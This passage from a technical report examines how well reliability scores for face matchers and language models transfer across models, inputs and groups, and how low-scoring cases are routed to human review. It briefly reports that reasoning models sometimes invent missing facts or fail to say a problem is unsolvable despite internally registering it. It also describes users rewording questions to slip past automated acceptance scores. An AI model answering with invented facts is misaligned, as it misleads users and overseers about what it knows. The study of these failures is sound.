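SER-FIQ requires a network with dropout and has to repeat its calculation many times. *FROQ* (2025) instead takes a summary value from each of several internal layers as the matcher processes the photograph, and averages them. It needs a set of calibration images, whose labels come from flipping the faces, adding noise and covering parts of them. Both methods need access to the matcher's internals, which a supplier has but its customers usually don't. A customer can still build a score from the matcher's similarity scores.

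### Swapping the labels of two matchers

In *Automated data annotation for training face image quality assessment algorithms*, Henniger tested whether one matcher's results could serve as quality labels for another. Henniger used ArcFace and FaceNet to compare 18,674 photographs with 121 reference portraits that met the passport rules, then calculated each photograph's utility separately for each matcher, using the kind of formula given earlier.

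Henniger then discarded photographs in order of their utility for one matcher, worst first, and measured the effect on the other using d′, the gap between average same-person and different-person similarity divided by a measure of their spread. If the utility labels are good, d′ rises quickly as the worst photographs are removed. Henniger concluded that a photograph's utility depends on the matcher.

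But the person taking the photograph doesn't know which matcher will process it, so Henniger compared several ways of combining the two utilities, including the minimum, maximum and mean. If a photograph has a utility of 70 (adequate) for one matcher and 20 (deficient) for the other, the mean is 45, which Henniger classes as marginal. Discarding photographs with a low mean utility significantly improved performance for both matchers, and Henniger recommends the mean for labelling training images.

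The experiment supports averaging over a known group of matchers, but it does not show that the average works for a matcher outside the group. Each matcher's own results made up half of the average, so the label already contained information about the errors it was used to predict. A stricter test would average the labels of several matchers and try the result on a matcher left out of the average. The experiment also used measured utilities, which are available only after the comparisons. A program in use has to predict them from the photograph.

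Averaging also hides disagreement between matchers that a review desk could use. If the desk serves the second matcher, it needs that matcher's score of 20, because the mean of 45 could place the photograph above the cut-off. The standard-setters' argument is strongest at the passport office, where nobody knows which matcher will be used later. A review desk's operator knows which matcher is in use and can check whether a score built from that matcher's results does better.

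### Scores for language models

A probe is the language-model score most closely tied to one model. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026), the Gemma model represents the end of a prompt as 2,560 numbers, and a simple probe gives each number a weight. Another model may use more or fewer numbers, and even if it uses 2,560, the number in a given position may not mean the same thing, so an operator can't simply reuse the weights. An operator could run the first model only for its probe and use the result to predict the second model's errors, much as OFIQ uses MagFace, but that would require testing on the second model's answers.

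Even the method for building a probe may work better on some models than on others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* applied one method to a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. On the collection of questions used to train it, the Llama probe was right 18.9 percentage points more often than a rule that always predicted the more common outcome. On other collections, its advantage was 15.2 points. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the same rule, on average, on other collections. A method's success with one model is therefore a poor reason to skip testing it on the next. The paper tested each probe only on the model it was built for, so the results don't show whether a probe built for one model works on another.

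An assessor that reads only the question is easier to reuse, because the same question can go to any model, but its predictions still describe the model whose results it was trained on. The best evidence that many of the same questions are hard for different models is the shared assessor of Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, which needed only about 100 results from each new model. But all the models in that experiment came from OpenAI, and models from different developers may have less in common.

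With the demand levels of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, only part of the score has to be built for each model. The ratings describe the question, so they can stay the same for every model, while a small assessor learns how each model's performance varies with them. Training that assessor is quick, so most of the work of adding a model is grading its answers.

One language model can also judge another's answers, but in the prover-verifier experiments the same verifier became misleading on a harder set of questions. Changing the questions can also affect a probe that is still used on its own model. When Jafar and colleagues moved probes to new collections of medical questions, the average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558. A study that changes both the model and the questions therefore can't show which change caused a score to fail.

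### What an update does to old labels

When a model is updated, some of the labels recording which questions it fails on can become wrong. Suppose the old version failed on 20 of 100 questions, and the new version corrects 12 of those failures but introduces 2 new ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, and 14 of the 100 labels are now wrong. A score that perfectly predicted the old version's failures would flag 20 questions, but the new version would fail on only 8 of them, and the score would miss the 2 new failures.

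If one version of a model fails on 10 of 100 questions and the other fails on 20, between 10 and 30 of the labels recording whether the model failed must have changed. The minimum is the difference between the two failure counts, and the maximum occurs if the versions fail on entirely different questions. If both versions fail on 10 questions, anywhere from 0 to 20 of the old labels may be wrong for the new version. A supplier's assurance that accuracy is unchanged is therefore weak evidence that an old reliability score still works.

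Changes in training can have much larger effects. In the self-assessment experiments described earlier, some models lost nearly all their mathematical ability after training on bare labels, so most of their recorded successes would have become useless. An ordinary commercial update should preserve far more, and the operator can check this by running the new version on a random sample of old questions.

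A language model's answers can vary between runs, which makes it harder to count the changes an update caused. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, two runs of the same version will give one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The operator should therefore also run the old version twice, if it is still available, and compare how often its results change between runs with how often results change after the update. Only the excess after the update is evidence that the update had an effect. Face matchers are easier to check, because the operator can repeat the comparisons on stored photographs of people whose identities are already known.

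The scoring program can change too. Biometric Update reports that Benjamin Tams of secunet, one of OFIQ's developers, advises against using versions older than 1.0.2 because they contain errors. He invited contributions but excluded new quality measures and changes to the output. Agencies need this stability to compare their scores, but it also slows adaptation to new matchers. The developers plan to replace OFIQ's face detector in version 2.0, after which operators should recheck their thresholds.

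### Testing every score on every model

One experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would give the same inputs to several models, build a score from each model's results, and test every score on every model. They would also build a common score for each model from the results of all the others. All the scores should use the same type of predictor and number of labels, and the test inputs should not have been used to build any of them.

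The table shows invented results for three matchers. Each fails on 100 of 10,000 test photographs, and reviewers can check the 500 with the lowest scores.

| Source of the score | A's failures caught | B's failures caught | C's failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's results | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| B's results | 50 | 60 | 32 |
| C's results | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Results of the other two matchers | 55 | 50 | 34 |

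Comparing scores within a column shows how well a score built for one model transfers to another. A's score catches 30 of C's failures and C's own score catches 35, a difference of only 5. On B's failures, A's score catches 15 fewer than B's own. A's score catches 70 of A's own failures, but the drop from 70 to 30 is a poor measure of transfer because most of C's failures are hard to predict with any of these scores.

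The last row tests the standard-setters' position, because each common score was built without data from the matcher whose failures it has to predict. For A, a tailored score catches 15 more failures per 10,000 photographs than the common one. If each error costs 50 and the reviewer is always right, this saves 750, which the operator can compare with the cost of building the score. For C, the tailored score catches only one more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The need for a tailored score may therefore differ between models, even within the same experiment.

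Existing studies cover only parts of such a table. The DHS study tested one common score on 16 systems, without a tailored score for comparison. NIST compared many scores but combined the results of 15 matchers. Terhörst and colleagues used each matcher's own score but did not swap scores between matchers. Henniger swapped the labels of two matchers but did not swap predictions made from the images.

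OFIQ's unified score should have its own row, since agencies already use it or plan to. For language models, the researchers should run each model several times on every question to separate lasting differences between models from random variation. They should also include two successive versions of at least one model. Testing the old version's score on the new version's failures would show how much of the score's value remains after an update.

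## Whether a score holds up on new inputs and across groups

A reliability score can stop working even if the deployed model never changes, because the inputs can change. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to build a score and the inputs it is later applied to. For example, a border agency may install new cameras, or customers may start asking a chatbot about a new product. Errors often become more common after such a change, so the operator has more need of the score, but its past results are a weaker guide to how well it works now.

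### Confident answers to unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) published an early study of this problem in language models, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage. They tested it on a mixture of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other collections. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but 18% to 48% of those in the other collections.

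BERT gave its answers lower probabilities on the unfamiliar questions, but those probabilities were still too high. Answers given a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. In an equal mix of the two, about 62.5% of these answers would be right, so a check of the whole mixture would suggest that the score is well calibrated, even though it is too low for SQuAD questions and too high for the others. Applying a single correction to both kinds would leave the order of the questions unchanged, so BERT would still answer too many of the unfamiliar ones.

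Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained one version only on SQuAD results and another on both SQuAD results and results from a second dataset, which was always different from the one used in the test. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer at two levels of accuracy.

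| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD results | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Oracle | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training on one unfamiliar collection helped slightly with another. It helped most when the two were similar, such as when both used web snippets. None of the other collections helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

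BERT is tiny by current standards, but newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images, under conditions such as increasing cloud and motion blur. On clean images, confidence was related to correctness. As conditions worsened, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero, and it became negative for the most overconfident models.

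A negative benefit means that the withheld predictions are more accurate than average. Suppose a model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 images, but on only 20 of the 100 where it is least confident. Withholding those 100 predictions lowers accuracy from 70% to 68.9%. A reviewer who received them would see 80 correct predictions and 20 errors, while the other 280 errors would go unreviewed.

### Predicting where a model will do badly

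An assessor doesn't rely on the model's confidence, so it might cope better with a new setting. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested a modest version of this idea in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* They trained predictors on a classifier's errors in one city or product category, then used the predictors to estimate its accuracy in others. They mainly measured whether the estimates ranked the cities or categories correctly, not how well the predictors identified individual errors.

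One dataset contained over 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities, which the classifiers had to label as offensive or not. The other contained Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, which they had to label as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy. The three larger language models learned from examples in the prompt, and the other two predictors learned through ordinary training.

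| Error predictor | Tweets by city | Reviews by category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Linear model based on word patterns | 0.126 | 0.346 |

The predictor that worked best on tweets did not work on reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews partly to accuracy varying less between categories (a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points) than between cities (2.8). When they artificially widened such differences, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. These predictors may therefore help an operator decide where to collect labels first, but the operator still needs some labels to know which predictor to trust.

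### Questions with no right answer

Some unfamiliar questions have no correct answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers also took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

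Researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each one declined to give a definite answer when it should have. Another language model judged whether each response had declined, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

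Training models to reason made the problem worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more time to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. In its reasoning, it sometimes expressed doubt or invented the missing facts before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models often don't report that a problem is unsolvable, even though their internal activity distinguishes such problems from solvable ones. A probe of that activity might therefore detect some of these cases.

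A score that predicts ordinary errors may not detect unanswerable questions. When Kamath and colleagues used their predictor to detect them, the system scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a rule that treated every question the same way.

In AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, a prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often and caused little unnecessary abstention. But the effect of such prompts varies between models. In 2026, Zong and colleagues gave three models questions that all had answers and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% and got about a third of those wrong. Llama 3 8B answered almost none. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are newer than the models in AbstentionBench, but neither is a flagship model.

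### Good inputs and wrong decisions

A sharp, well-lit photograph of an impostor who looks like the passport holder should get a high quality score. The score is correct about the photograph even though the match is false. Taking another picture would not help, because the two people would still look alike.

NIST ranks quality programs only by how well they predict false non-matches, so its rankings don't show how well the programs help stop impostors. Suppose 10,000 impostors try to pass a gate with a false match rate of 0.1%, and 10 succeed. If image quality is unrelated to resemblance, rejecting the worst 5% of photographs has only about a 40% chance of stopping any of those 10. To stop more impostors, the agency can raise the matching threshold or also require a fingerprint, though either will delay some honest travellers.

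Language models make a similar error when they have learned a wrong answer to a clear, ordinary question. The question looks easy, the samples agree, and the model is confident, so several of the scores described earlier miss the error. An assessor can learn to flag such questions only if someone has found similar errors and added them to its record.

### How withholding answers can widen a gap

A score can improve overall accuracy while making a model less accurate for one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on images and text. In one of their examples, a model detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid with high confidence in untreated patients,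 who most need the diagnosis.

In a made-up example, group A has 900 patients for whom the tube is a good clue, and group B has 100 for whom it is misleading. The operator withholds every low-confidence prediction.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before withholding | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Predictions withheld | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Errors among those withheld | 70 | 26 | 96 |
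| Right among the rest | 680 of 700 (97%) | 16 of 50 (32%) | 696 of 750 (93%) |

The filter raises overall accuracy among the answers it keeps from 85% to 93%, but lowers group B's from 40% to 32% because the model is confident in many of its errors there. Even if a reviewer corrected every withheld error, this would fix 70 of group A's 90 errors but only 26 of group B's 60.

Jones and colleagues compare such a filter with a hypothetical one that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but ignores confidence and group when choosing which ones. In this example, the hypothetical filter would keep about 82% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones in each group. Group B's accuracy would rise to about 60%, compared with 32% under the confidence-based filter. The gap is large because the model's confidence is misleading for group B.

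They also proved when withholding the least confident predictions lowers a group's accuracy on the rest. A prediction's *margin* is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins form a symmetric bell curve, withholding raises accuracy when the group starts above 50% and lowers it when the group starts below 50%. The same holds for many other symmetric distributions.

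The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when every group improves. When Jones and colleagues withheld half of the predictions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. They chose five datasets on which models were known to learn misleading clues, so their results show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is.

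### Face quality across groups

Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, tested eight quality programs with three face matchers on 20,000 photographs of 800 people, balanced by sex and across four racial groups. For each group, they drew the error-versus-discard curve and divided it by the group's starting error. An area of 1 under this curve means discarding low-scoring images did not reduce error on average, and a smaller area means it reduced error more.

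Differences between the sexes were mostly small. Differences by race were larger, and the programs designed for faces usually helped most with White people. For CR-FIQA with the ArcFace matcher, the area (lower is better) was 0.376 for White people, 0.493 for Indian people, 0.512 for Asian people and 0.527 for Black people. The areas for NIQE, a general image metric, varied much less, from 0.834 to 0.867. But CR-FIQA reduced errors more in its worst group than NIQE did in any group, so choosing NIQE because it is more equal would leave every group worse off.

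This measure shows how much each group benefits from discarding poor images, but not how often each group's photographs are rejected. Yang and colleagues at NIST examined that more directly. They scored immigration photographs of people born in six regions, such as West Africa and East Asia, and separated the results by sex. The photographs came from an attended setting with a dedicated capture device, where people were told to remove their glasses, face the camera and keep a neutral expression, so differences in scores between groups should come from the quality programs rather than the cameras or people's behaviour.

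NIST plots each program's scores by group and says that, ideally, the distributions would be identical. If they differ, a fixed cut-off could reject or send for review more photographs from one group than another. This requirement is reasonable for a defect detector, because an exposure measure that gave people with darker skin lower scores in the same light would reject photographs that have no defect.

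Equal distributions are harder to justify for a score meant to predict a matcher's errors. Suppose the matcher fails on 100 of 10,000 people in one group and on 300 of 10,000 in another. A perfect score would flag exactly those people. If the agency required 200 reviews from each group, it would waste 100 reviews in the first group and miss 100 failures in the second. The problem is the matcher's unequal failure rates, which equalising the scores would hide.

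Even when a flag is accurate, the person checked may miss a connection, have to submit another passport photograph, or be treated with suspicion in front of other travellers. If a low score comes from the person's face rather than the conditions, it may recur on every trip, and a new photograph won't fix it. An agency should therefore measure, for each group, how many people it stopped whose photographs would have matched. A group with more matching failures may need more checks, but that would not justify a higher rate of false alarms.

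### People who want a low score

Most travellers want the face matcher to recognise them, but a person on a watchlist does not. That person can make a match less likely by looking down, moving during the exposure or covering part of their face. The past failure rate at a given score is a poor guide to how often the matcher will fail on such people, because they deliberately alter their images to avoid a match.

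If the agency skips the watchlist search when a photograph gets a low quality score, people can avoid the search by providing a poor photograph. They gain much less from doing so if the agency requires a new picture and sends repeated failures to an officer. The score is useful in that case even though it doesn't show whether the poor photograph was deliberate.

An image-quality score gives less protection against someone who wants a false match. A *morph* is a blend of two people's photographs that may match both of them, and it can be sharp and well lit. NIST tests morph-detection programs separately from quality programs.

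Users can also try to raise a model's score by rewording their questions. Suppose a company automatically accepts an answer when its score is high enough, and each wording of a doubtful question has a 10% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten wordings has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The company can make this harder by limiting the number of attempts and hiding the scores, or by sending a question to review if any wording of it gets a low score.

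### Keeping a score useful

One remedy is to refit the score on recent cases. Kamath and colleagues' results support this, although adding another collection gave them only a small improvement. When they had examples from the collection used in the test, adding them to BERT's training data worked better than using them to train the separate predictor. An operator who can't retrain the deployed model can still update the predictor or its threshold. Without new labels, the error rate is not guaranteed, as Terven and colleagues note about a filter they applied to new questions.

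Recent cases are most informative when the operator labels some that received high scores. If people review only low-scoring cases, they never see confident errors, so the score can get worse without anyone noticing. In a *random audit*, people check a random sample of the cases that the model decided itself. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among the cases the model decides is below about 1%. This holds even if the score is misleading, provided the sample is random and the reviewers can recognise an error.

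A random sample of all cases can miss a problem in a small group. If a group accounts for 5% of cases, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the model fails on 10% of that group, there is about a one in five chance that those 15 cases contain no errors. The operator should therefore sample small groups and new kinds of input more heavily. The error predictors of Rammouz and colleagues could help choose which cases to sample, but some of the sample should stay random because the predictors can be wrong.

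Random audits are a poor way to find impostors at a border. If one accepted traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one, and the reviewer may not notice them. A border agency can learn more by testing its face matcher on pairs of similar-looking people whose identities it already knows.

Another remedy is to have a separate program detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to review. The satellite results support a separate check, because the models' own confidence did not reveal the shift. Kamath and colleagues object that reviewing every unfamiliar question would be too cautious, since BERT answered over 40% of them correctly in most of the unfamiliar collections. Their objection matters when reviewers are scarce, but BERT's error rate on these questions was far above the 10% break-even point from the earlier costs. An operator with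 enough reviewers should therefore have them all checked, unless a score can pick out a safer subset.

Jones and colleagues reduced the differences between groups by training the model to lower the error rate of its worst group. This made accuracy more equal before any predictions were withheld, and withholding uncertain predictions then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group. The method requires a label for each person's group during training, but not when the model is in use. Without those labels, an operator can't use this method or easily find out whether withholding predictions makes one group worse off.

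## What happens when low-scoring cases go to human review

A reliability score determines which cases people review. The number of errors left after review also depends on the reviewers, who miss some of the model's errors and change some of its correct decisions to wrong ones.

### Ten thousand cases and a thousand reviews

Suppose a deployed model decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and reviewers have time for 1,000. With a fairly good score, the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases include 300 of the failures. The reviewers correct 80% of these, which leaves 60. They also wrongly change 3% of the 700 correct decisions they review, which adds 21 errors. The other 200 failures are among the 9,000 cases nobody reviews, so 281 errors remain.

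If the operator draws the 1,000 cases at random, only about 50 of them are failures. The reviewers correct 40 of these but change about 28 right decisions to wrong ones. The reviews therefore remove only 11 or 12 errors, and about 489 remain.

The table varies the reviewers' skill. With no review at all, 500 errors would remain.

| Failures corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left, cases chosen by score | Errors left, cases chosen at random |
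|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 200 | 450 |
| 80% | 3% | 281 | 489 |
| 50% | 3% | 371 | 504 |
| 80% | 10% | 330 | 555 |
| 20% | 10% | 510 | 585 |

In the last row, review adds more errors than it removes, even among the cases chosen by score. If reviewers wrongly change 3% of correct decisions, they need to correct 7% of the failures they see for score-based review to reduce errors, and 57% for random review. A good score makes mediocre reviewers useful because they see fewer correct decisions for each failure.

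Review is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the reviews. With the earlier costs of 50 for an error and 5 for a review, 1,000 reviews have to prevent at least 100 errors to break even. The reviewers in the main example prevent 219, and they would break even if they corrected about 40% of the failures they reviewed. Reviewing 1,000 random cases can't break even, because even perfect reviewers would prevent only 50 errors.

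Reviewing more cases can also increase the number of errors. If the same reviewers checked all 10,000 cases, they would miss 100 failures and spoil 285 right decisions, leaving 385 errors, 104 more than when they checked only 1,000. For these reviewers, a review lowers the expected number of errors only if the model's chance of failure on the case is above 3.6%. Including the cost of the review raises that threshold to about 16%. The model fails on only 2.2% of the 9,000 cases they didn't check, so reviewing more of those would add errors unless the score could pick out a riskier group among them.

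Most of the remaining errors are in cases that nobody reviewed. Training the reviewers to correct every failure they see would remove another 60 errors. A better score that sent 400 failures to review instead of 300 would remove 83.

The number of flagged cases also varies from day to day. Suppose a fixed threshold flags 1,500 cases when reviewers have time for 1,000, and the 500 least risky cases contain 50 failures. The reviewers could handle only the riskiest 1,000 or hurry through all 1,500. Assuming they turn correct decisions into wrong ones at the same rate either way, hurrying prevents more errors only if they still correct more than about 72% of the failures. If the threshold is set outside the model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, the operator can adjust how many cases go to review each day.

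### Sending the cases that people do better

The calculation assumed that reviewers are equally good on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising one kind of melanoma, a skin cancer. The model should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

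Madras and colleagues' method, *learning to defer*, trains a model to minimise the combined errors of the model and the person, counting the model's error when it decides and the person's error when it defers. Ordinary training with a reject option applies the same penalty to every rejected case. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same on every case, as in the simplest form of Chow's rule.

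The experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. Some of the simulated decision-makers were accurate but ignored fairness, some were strongly biased, and some were unreliable on particular groups. Learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the model and decision-maker combined. The results show that a model can exploit patterns in people's errors, but they don't show how regular those patterns are in a real office.

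Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train a network to follow the optimal deferral rule given earlier. When only errors count, that means deferring if the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. The network gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its outputs for the possible labels, and all the outputs add up to 1. Each training case needs a true label and a record of what the person decided. The loss for one case is

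−log p(true label) − e × log p(defer)

where e is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The network is therefore always rewarded for a high output on the true label, and is also rewarded for a high output on "defer" when the person was right.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of input, label A is correct 70% of the time and label B 30%, while the person is right 80% of the time. The outputs that minimise the average loss are these three probabilities divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives 0.39 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" is highest, so the case goes to the person. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.38 for "defer", and the model would answer A.

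A simpler method is to train the model as usual, train a separate predictor of the person's success, and compare the model's chance of being right with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can make poor use of a model with limited capacity. In their example, a person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate the labels with one straight line. A line trained on everyone fits neither group well. If training accounts for the person's strengths, the model can fit the smaller group well and defer the larger one to the person. An operator who can't retrain the deployed model has to use the simpler method.

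*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) asks how a person could outperform a model that already makes the best possible use of its input. One answer is that the person may have other information, which Mozannar and Sontag's setup allows for. For example, a border officer can ask a traveller about recent facial surgery, which the face-matching model can't do.

The hardest part in practice is collecting people's decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the best cases to send to review may be ones where the model is less uncertain but people outperform it. An operator who has only sent low-scoring cases to review can't know which cases those are, so some reviewers also have to decide a sample of higher-scoring cases. The records of their decisions go out of date as people learn, tire or leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026)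 addresses reviewers whose skill changes over time.

CoDoC, an early medical application from Google DeepMind (2023), is designed to decide when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to defer to clinicians. It learns from the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses, and doesn't change the AI. Compared with double reading in a UK breast screening programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from existing records, and Google DeepMind described the setting as hypothetical.

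*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system of this kind, which assesses liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Using this difference to choose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

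The best evidence from real clinics comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to Hospital Healthcare. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

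*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

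| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 76 more cancers. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers. Many of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have become interval cancers, though finding them early may still have helped. They raise the sensitivity figure whether or not finding them early helped.

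The interval cancer rate, the stricter test, was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its main goal. The trial shows that a hospital can remove almost half of the readings without a large increase in missed cancers, but not that interval cancers fall.

The trial is weaker evidence for reliability scores, because its score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that the AI is wrong. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the software is calibrated to give each score to roughly 10% of examinations. Even if every cancer found at screening had been in the top tenth, about 94% of the women with a score of 10 would have had no detected cancer. A second radiologist read their examinations because cancer was more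 likely, regardless of the AI's confidence. If the AI had mistaken a cancer for healthy tissue with high confidence, the examination would have had a low score and only one reader.

The design also makes it impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the choice of one or two readers and how much from the marks on the images.

A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues came closer to testing a reliability score. Their AI produced both a probability of cancer and a measure of its certainty about that assessment. The AI's assessment was final when its certainty was high, and two radiologists assessed the other cases. According to Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%*, this reduced the radiologists' work by about 38% without changing the recall or cancer detection rate. But the study used old mammograms, taken between 2003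 and 2018 according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. They included only 34 interval cancers, too few to estimate precisely how many cancers the AI would miss on its own.

In another trial, no radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated low-risk. According to a summary of the 2026 results by the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, radiologists had 63.6% less work and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. However, the recall rate was 14.8% higher, more than the researchers had been prepared to accept. More recalls mean that more healthy women return for tests, and a measure of radiologists' reading time doesn't include that burden.

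These results may also depend on local equipment and patients. When researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports.

### What to show the reviewer

Many studies of human review only simulate the handover. Researchers collect people's decisions and the model's decisions on the same cases, then calculate what would have happened if some cases had gone to people and the rest to the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) warns that these results may be misleading, because people may decide differently when they know that the AI has withheld its answer.

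In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2021) used real data from wildlife conservation and varied whether people saw the AI's prediction and whether they were told that the AI had deferred. People's accuracy improved significantly when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction.

A model's wrong prediction can mislead a reviewer through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. This is more dangerous in the review pile because the model is wrong more often there, on 30% of cases in the main example, compared with 5% overall. A reviewer who has learned to trust the model on ordinary cases will trust it too much on these.

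The 2025 study of automation bias found that withholding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negatives, meaning they more often missed a condition that was present. Perhaps some of them took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find.

The two studies differ in their tasks and participants, so their results don't conflict. A message can raise overall accuracy and still increase the more harmful kind of error. How much a message changes reviewers' decisions matters as much as the quality of the score. In the main example, if a message's wording led reviewers to correct 60% of the failures they saw instead of 80%, the number of remaining errors would rise from 281 to 341.

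An operator can test the wording of messages on real reviewers by randomly assigning them different versions. The cases under review should include some whose correct outcome is known, so that the operator can measure how many failures reviewers correct and how many right decisions they wrongly change. The operator should count misses and false alarms separately, because a drop in one can offset a rise in the other in a combined count.

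Hiding the model's output is easy when the task is to compare two faces, but it takes more work when the output is a long written answer, because the reviewer has to write one from scratch instead of checking a draft. As a compromise, the reviewer could note their own main conclusion before reading the draft. This precaution may be worthwhile for language models, given how often people accepted wrong answers in Zhou and Steyvers's experiments.

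### Testing an agent together with its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing an AI agent and its review process as one system. If the agent decides a share c of the cases alone and is right on a fraction a of them, and reviewers are right on a fraction h of the rest, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

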